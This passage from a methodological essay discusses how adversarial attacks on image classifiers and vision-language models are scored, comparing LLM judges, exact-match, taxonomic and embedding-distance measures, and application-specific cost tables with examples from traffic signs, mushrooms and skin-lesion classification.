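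Judges can also be more reliable for some models' answers than for others. *VRIQ* (2026) asked people and GPT-5.2 whether 1,045 descriptions correctly identified what was in a picture. The people and GPT-5.2 agreed on 92.8% of the descriptions, ranging from 89.0% for those by Qwen2.5-VL to 97.1% for those by an older LLaVA model. If a judge accepts wrong answers more often than it rejects correct ones, or the reverse, a difference in scores between two attacked models may come partly from the judge.

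The direction of a judge's mistakes matters even when there are few of them. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), a judge that marked answers as correct or wrong agreed with people on 297 of 300 items and marked a correct answer as wrong on the other three. Such mistakes can make an attack look more successful than it was, although three cases are too few to establish a pattern.

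Agreement between two models is weaker evidence than agreement with people, because two models may make the same mistakes. Liu and Lao report a kappa of 0.77 between their judge and another language model, Claude Opus 4.7, for whether the target appeared, although they describe the check as "against a human labeller".

Judges whose scores are strongly correlated can still produce different success rates. Shahgir and colleagues had two judges, Qwen-3.8-27B and GPT-6.1 Terra, score the same 36,000 pairs of descriptions. The scores had a correlation of 0.937, but Terra's were 0.116 higher on average, enough to push many pairs over the cut-off of 0.5. On one set of ImageNet pictures, the same attack's average success rate across six open models was 72.6% with Qwen as the judge and 82.4% with Terra. On ObjectNet, another set of object photographs, the rates were 53.6% and 68.6%.

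The comparison between attacks depended less on the choice of judge. Shahgir and colleagues' new starting point for the attack raised its success on the ImageNet pictures by 3.7 points with Qwen as the judge and by 2.9 with Terra. They also plot the improvement under both judges for a range of cut-offs, which shows how much the result depends on the choice of 0.5.

For three commercial models, with Qwen as the judge and without the new starting point, the attack succeeded on 69.1% of the ImageNet pictures for Claude Opus 5.5, 45.5% for Gemini 4 Argon and 31.9% for GPT-6.1 Sol. The comparison of judges covers only the six open models, but if Terra were as lenient on the commercial models, using it as the judge would raise all three rates. Anyone comparing these rates with another paper's would need to know that both used the same judge and cut-off.

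## What would make one score fairer than another

Two penalty tables can rank the same attacks differently even when they use the same label distances. Suppose we run three attacks on the same 100 images, all of which the classifier labels correctly before the attacks, and the distances range from 0 to 1.

| Attack | Labels changed | At distance 0.1 | At distance 0.45 | At distance 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
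| A | 95 | 90 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 60 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| C | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Four simple scores put these attacks in four different orders.

| Score | A | B | C | Order, strongest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.00 | C, A, B |
| Mean distance over all images | 0.135 | 0.30 | 0.45 | C, B, A |
| Mean distance over errors | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.45 | B, C, A |
| Share of images moved further than 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0 | B, A, C |

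Attack A never comes first here, but it can with a different penalty table. If distances of 0.1 and 0.45 both get a penalty of 0.45, and a distance of 0.9 gets a penalty of 1, A scores 0.455, C scores 0.45 and B scores 0.435. This table never penalizes a nearer label more than a more distant one. So any of the three attacks can come first.

### Three meanings of "fair"

A score is fair between attacks if no attack gains or loses for a reason unrelated to its strength. A graded score fails here if it marks down an attack for stopping at the first wrong label when nobody asked it to go further. Targeted attacks need similar care. Mopuri and colleagues suggest that a targeted attack should also succeed if it produces a label similar to its target, so an attacker who wants "speed limit 80" would get credit for "speed limit 70". (Their printed formula gives 1 to labels that are unlike the target,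 so it counts failures instead.)

Comparing models fairly requires the same measure for every model, which rules out scores taken from each network's own weights. It also requires a label list that doesn't favour any one model.

In the third sense, a fair score is higher when the attack does more harm, which matters to a reader who wants to know the risk. A higher success rate doesn't guarantee more harm, even if the rate compares two models fairly.

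### Five tests

The table shows how the three kinds of score do on five tests. Each kind fails at least one test, and embedding distance does worst because it depends on the most choices.

| Test | Exact match | Taxonomic distance | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the score stay the same when one label is split into two synonyms? | No | Only if both synonyms share one entry | Only if both get the same vector |
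| Does it rank errors by harm? | No, all errors are equal | Only where harm follows similarity | Only where harm follows similarity |
| Is it independent of the attacked model? | Yes | Yes, unless the model was trained on the tree | Only if the vectors come from another model |
| Does the winner stay the same whatever cut-off or source of distances the evaluator chooses? | Yes, it has neither | No | No |
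| Does it support a worst-case claim? | Yes, with a strong attack or a proof | Only if the attack maximises this score | Only if the attack maximises this score |

Exact match can count synonyms as errors. Suppose a classifier labels 100 pictures of laptops correctly, and an attack changes none of its answers. If the label "laptop" is then split into "laptop" and "notebook", and the classifier chooses between them at random, exact match counts about half of the answers as errors when the recorded label is still "laptop", even though the classifier recognises portable computers as well as before.

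A taxonomy reduces this penalty but may not remove it, because two labels with separate entries are at least one step apart. Splitting a label can also change distances elsewhere. If "husky" becomes a category with two synonyms below it, the small tree gains a level, and the cat is then further from the malamute though neither label has changed. Embeddings avoid this problem if the score uses the distances directly, but a score based on ranks changes whenever someone adds a label.

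A score's independence from the attacked model matters mainly when comparing models. Exact match comes closest to full independence, but the recorded labels it uses can still favour classifiers that have learned ImageNet's labelling patterns.

An evaluator's choice of score can change how networks rank in practice. By reporting only one of the two graded scores from Mopuri and colleagues, an evaluator could have presented ResNet-152 as either the best or the worst of their four networks. Exact match gives evaluators less freedom, though they can still change the list of labels or the limit on the attack.

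One check shows whether the choice of cut-off matters. For each distance, count the errors at that distance or beyond.

| Attack | Errors at 0.1 or more | At 0.45 or more | At 0.9 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |

If one attack has at least as many errors as another in every column, it can't score lower under any cut-off, or under any table of penalties that never fall as distance rises. None of these three attacks beats another in every column, which is why their order is so easy to change. A fourth attack that changed 60 labels at distance 0.1 and 40 at distance 0.9 would have counts of 100, 40 and 40, so it would do at least as well as A and B under any such penalties. A different source of distances could still change the result, so the check is worth repeating with a second source.

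Exact match has its clearest advantage in worst-case claims. If a classifier labels a husky picture correctly under every allowed change, no allowed change can make it answer "wolf" or "aeroplane", so the picture's penalty is 0 under any penalty table that assigns 0 to correct answers. A low average distance doesn't rule out a large error on an individual picture.

### When harm doesn't follow similarity

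Label distance ranks errors by harm only if similar labels are safer to confuse. Traffic signs are a good test because most pairs of signs are close in meaning. Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, contrast two common errors. Reading a speed limit of 20 as 70 could make a car accelerate beyond a safe speed, while reading a school crossing as a cycle crossing is generally less dangerous because both signs warn the driver to take care. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026), a study of attacks on sign classifiers, also identifies confusion between speed limits as potentially safety-critical.

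A taxonomy would probably put the two speed limits at least as close together as the two crossings, so it would not show that the first error is worse. The difference between the two speeds would be a better measure, but like any symmetric distance, it penalizes reading 70 as 20 as much as reading 20 as 70. Reading 70 as 20 can cause trouble on a fast road, but it at least makes the car slow down.

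The same problem arises with mushrooms in a biological tree. The genus *Amanita* includes both the deadly death cap and the edible Caesar's mushroom, so confusing them would be an error of distance 1, the smallest possible. Confusing two edible mushrooms from different families would count as a larger error, even though it might not harm anyone who ate them. *Danish Fungi 2020* (2021) and *FungiTastic* (2024), which describe collections of mushroom photographs, treat mistaking a poisonous species for an edible one as much worse than the reverse.

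Counting how harmful errors are, as well as how frequent, can change which classifier ranks first, even without an attack. *Fine-Grained Classification for Poisonous Fungi Identification with Transfer Learning* (Chiu, Heil and colleagues, 2024) reports results from a mushroom competition that scored both accuracy and a penalty for confusing poisonous with edible species. The combined score adds this penalty to the ordinary error rate, so lower scores are better.

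| Entry, public test pictures | Accuracy | Poison cost | Combined cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First place | 70.8% | 0.070 | 0.362 |
| Second place | 76.1% | 0.168 | 0.408 |
| Chiu and colleagues, after the competition | 79.0% | 0.165 | 0.375 |

The first-place entry made the most mistakes of the three and had the lowest combined cost. An exact-match ranking would have put it last.

In a video surveillance example, Jeanneret and colleagues consider it harmless to misread "playing" as "running", because the two actions are close in meaning, but say that misreading "robbing" as "running" could have severe consequences. The second error is severe because nobody calls the police, which would be true however close the two labels were. The reverse error, misreading "running" as "robbing", raises a false alarm about a jogger. A program that measures how much people exercise would have no use for the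 label "robbing", and confusing "playing" with "running" might be its most important error.

In the bedroom example from Zhao and colleagues, similarity is a better guide, since "living room" still reveals that the picture shows the inside of a home, while a distant label such as "beach" would hide it. But someone who wants to hide only that the picture shows a bedroom might be satisfied with "living room", even though the distance between the labels is the same.

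The harm from a wrong label depends on what someone does with it. Similar things often call for similar actions, so calling a kuvasz a Great Pyrenees usually does no harm. This doesn't hold when a task divides a category into things that call for different actions, as in reading road signs or identifying mushrooms.

A distance-based score can then give too little weight to the riskiest errors. Gao and colleagues use failure mode and effects analysis, a standard engineering method that multiplies the probability of each failure by its severity to get the risk. Classifiers tend to confuse things that look alike, so those errors have a high probability. If the score gives them a low severity without accounting for their consequences, it may hide the largest risks. Under attack, the probability also depends on which errors the attacker wants, so past error rates are a poor guide to it.

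### Costs set by the application

The alternative is to start with the application and decide how much harm each error would do. Zhang and Evans (2018) do this in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* with a cost table whose entries represent harm to whoever uses the classifier. They argue that in security, only some errors benefit an attacker. For example, mistaking a malicious program for a harmless one is worse than the reverse.

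One of their tables uses the example of a forged cheque. The classifier reads handwritten digits, and the forger gains only if it reads a digit as a larger one. When it does, the penalty is the square of the difference between the two digits; otherwise it is zero. Reading 1 as 7 therefore has a penalty of 36 and reading 7 as 1 has none, although the two digits look equally alike in both cases.

Zhang and Evans don't rely on an attack to measure the cost. They use a method that can sometimes prove that no change within the limit will produce a given wrong label. If the method can't rule out a label, its penalty counts:

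robust cost = (1/M) · Σ C(y, j) · 1[the method can't rule out label j]

The sum covers every picture and every wrong label j, and M is the number of pictures for which at least one error carries a penalty. The sum includes the penalties for all the labels that the method can't rule out, so the result can be larger than any harm an attacker could cause. Suppose that, for one picture, the method can't rule out two labels with penalties of 10 each and one with a penalty of 1. The picture adds 21 to the sum, but an attacker can produce only one of these labels at a time, so the worst possible penalty is 10. Counting only the largest penalty for each picture would give an upper limit on the worst-case average.

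Zhang and Evans then trained networks to reduce the robust cost and compared them with networks trained to resist every error equally. In another test, on CIFAR-10's vehicle pictures, they weighted mistaking a vehicle for an animal ten times as heavily as mistaking it for another vehicle.

| Task | Ordinary error, equal training | Ordinary error, cost-based training | Robust cost, equal training | Robust cost, cost-based training |
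|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, smaller read as larger | 3.39% | 3.47% | 2.245 | 0.947 |
| Digits, larger read as smaller | 3.39% | 3.13% | 3.344 | 1.549 |
| CIFAR-10 vehicles | 31.80% | 26.19% | 4.183 | 3.095 |

The robust cost fell in all three tasks, with little or no loss of ordinary accuracy. Zhang and Evans's explanation is that training against all errors equally uses up much of a network's capacity on errors that don't matter. But they invented the costs, and they admit that neither dataset has an obvious security use. The vehicle table is another similarity score, since it isn't based on an application in which "frog" would be a more harmful answer than "ship".

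The digit pairs that were hardest to protect were mostly look-alikes. With equal training, the method couldn't rule out an attack that turned a 9 into a 4 for about 10% of the nines, compared with only 0.26% of the ones for an attack that turned a 1 into a 9. Similarity therefore helps predict which errors an attacker can cause, even where it is a poor measure of how much harm those errors do.

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, extend the idea to larger networks. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to a picture many times and takes the classifier's most common answer. If that answer is common enough, one can prove that it stays the same for every change to the picture within a certain L2 distance, called the certified radius:

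radius = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

Here σ is the noise strength, p is the share of noisy copies that get the most common answer, and q is the share that get the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve. Xin and colleagues replace the runner-up with the most common answer that carries a penalty.

Only the label "wolf" matters for the sheep farmer's camera. Suppose 60% of the noisy copies of a husky picture are labelled "husky", 30% "malamute" and 5% "wolf", and σ is 0.5. The standard radius is 0.19, because a slightly larger change might produce "malamute". The radius for "wolf" is 0.47. Exact match would count this picture as unprotected against an attacker with a limit of 0.4, who may be able to change the label but can't set off the alarm.

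Xin and colleagues also tested classifiers that tell malignant from benign skin lesions, weighting a missed malignant lesion ten times as heavily as a false alarm. The eight training methods they compared had similar accuracy, from 80.5% to 83.2%, but detected anywhere from 0.8% to 41.3% of the malignant lesions. Their own method detected the most, though it still missed more than half, and had the lowest certified cost, 1.17, compared with 1.41 for the next best. The networks in these experiments are small by current standards, and there seem to be no comparable results for the vision-language models of 2026.

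Counting a missed cancer as 10 times as bad as a false alarm is a judgement, and a different ratio could change which classifier ranks better. Suppose an attacker can make one classifier miss 4 malignant lesions and raise 10 false alarms, and make another miss 2 and raise 40. At 10 to 1, the first has a weighted total of 50 and the second 60, so the first ranks better. At 20 to 1, the totals are 90 and 80, and the second ranks better. Researchers can report the ratio at which the ranking changes, which here is 15 to 1. The evaluator still has to choose a ratio when the table is based on the application, but doctors can argue about whether a missed cancer is 10 or 20 times as bad as a false alarm. They have no similar basis for choosing a cosine cutoff of 0.1.

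Penalizing some confusions more than others doesn't require filling in a large table by hand. The 2023 snake-identification competition described in *Watch out Venomous Snake Species* (2023) had 1,784 species, and so more than three million possible confusions. Its scoring groups them into four kinds, according to whether the correct and predicted species are venomous or harmless.

Sometimes the task determines which misclassifications should count. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, tested attacks on a classifier that only decides whether a picture shows a dog. They grouped all of ImageNet's dog breeds into one class and attacked only pictures of dogs. Changing a label from husky to malamute therefore doesn't count as a success, while changing it to cat or aeroplane counts equally. They call this a toy benchmark, but it resembles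 a filter that only has to separate unwanted content from everything else.

When each label in a task corresponds to a different decision, exact match is the right score and needs no taxonomy or embedding. It also passes the synonym test, because "laptop" and "notebook" would both be "not a dog". Some complaints about exact match on ImageNet are really about its list of 1,000 labels, which no particular user asked for.

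The main limit of setting error penalties by application is that ImageNet is a general benchmark, with no single user whose losses could fill the table of penalties. Confusing two dog breeds may not matter to someone sorting holiday photographs, but it matters a great deal to a kennel club. If a researcher invents a user to fill the table, the score becomes more precise but no more informative.

### Keep exact match, replace it or report both

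Anyone can recompute exact match from the predictions, it has no cut-off to adjust, and a classifier that passes is safe from every kind of error within the limit. These are good reasons to keep it for claims about robustness, provided it accepts every label that is true of the picture. They are weaker reasons to use it for ranking attacks, because it gives attacks A and C almost the same score even though nearly all of A's errors are mild.

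Zhao and colleagues would instead count a picture of a mug as adversarial if the classifier calls it a "turnip", but not if the classifier calls it a "cup". This matches how most people would describe the two results, and some rule of this kind is necessary when nobody knows the classifier's label list. But it discards evidence that the attacker could control the answer at all. A researcher who wants to know whether a classifier is stable should count the change from "mug" to "cup" if the classifier had both labels to choose from and only one was true.

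Jeanneret and colleagues report both a rate (robust accuracy) and a severity (the average distance over errors). For the three attacks above, the pairs would be 95% and 0.14 for A, 60% and 0.50 for B, and 100% and 0.45 for C. This is much better than either number alone because it shows that A's errors are common but mostly mild. However, B and C still look similar in severity, even though half of B's errors are at distance 0.9 and none of C's are. Reporting the number of errors at each distance would show this difference and take only slightly more space.

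Reporting both is the best default for a general benchmark, with distances from a source that the evaluator chose before running the attacks, but it doesn't measure the risk to a particular user. To measure that, the evaluator needs a table of how harmful each error would be to that user, and an attack that searches for the most harmful ones. Researchers could publish the label that each attacked picture received so that users can apply their own tables, but this would cover only the errors that the original attack produced.
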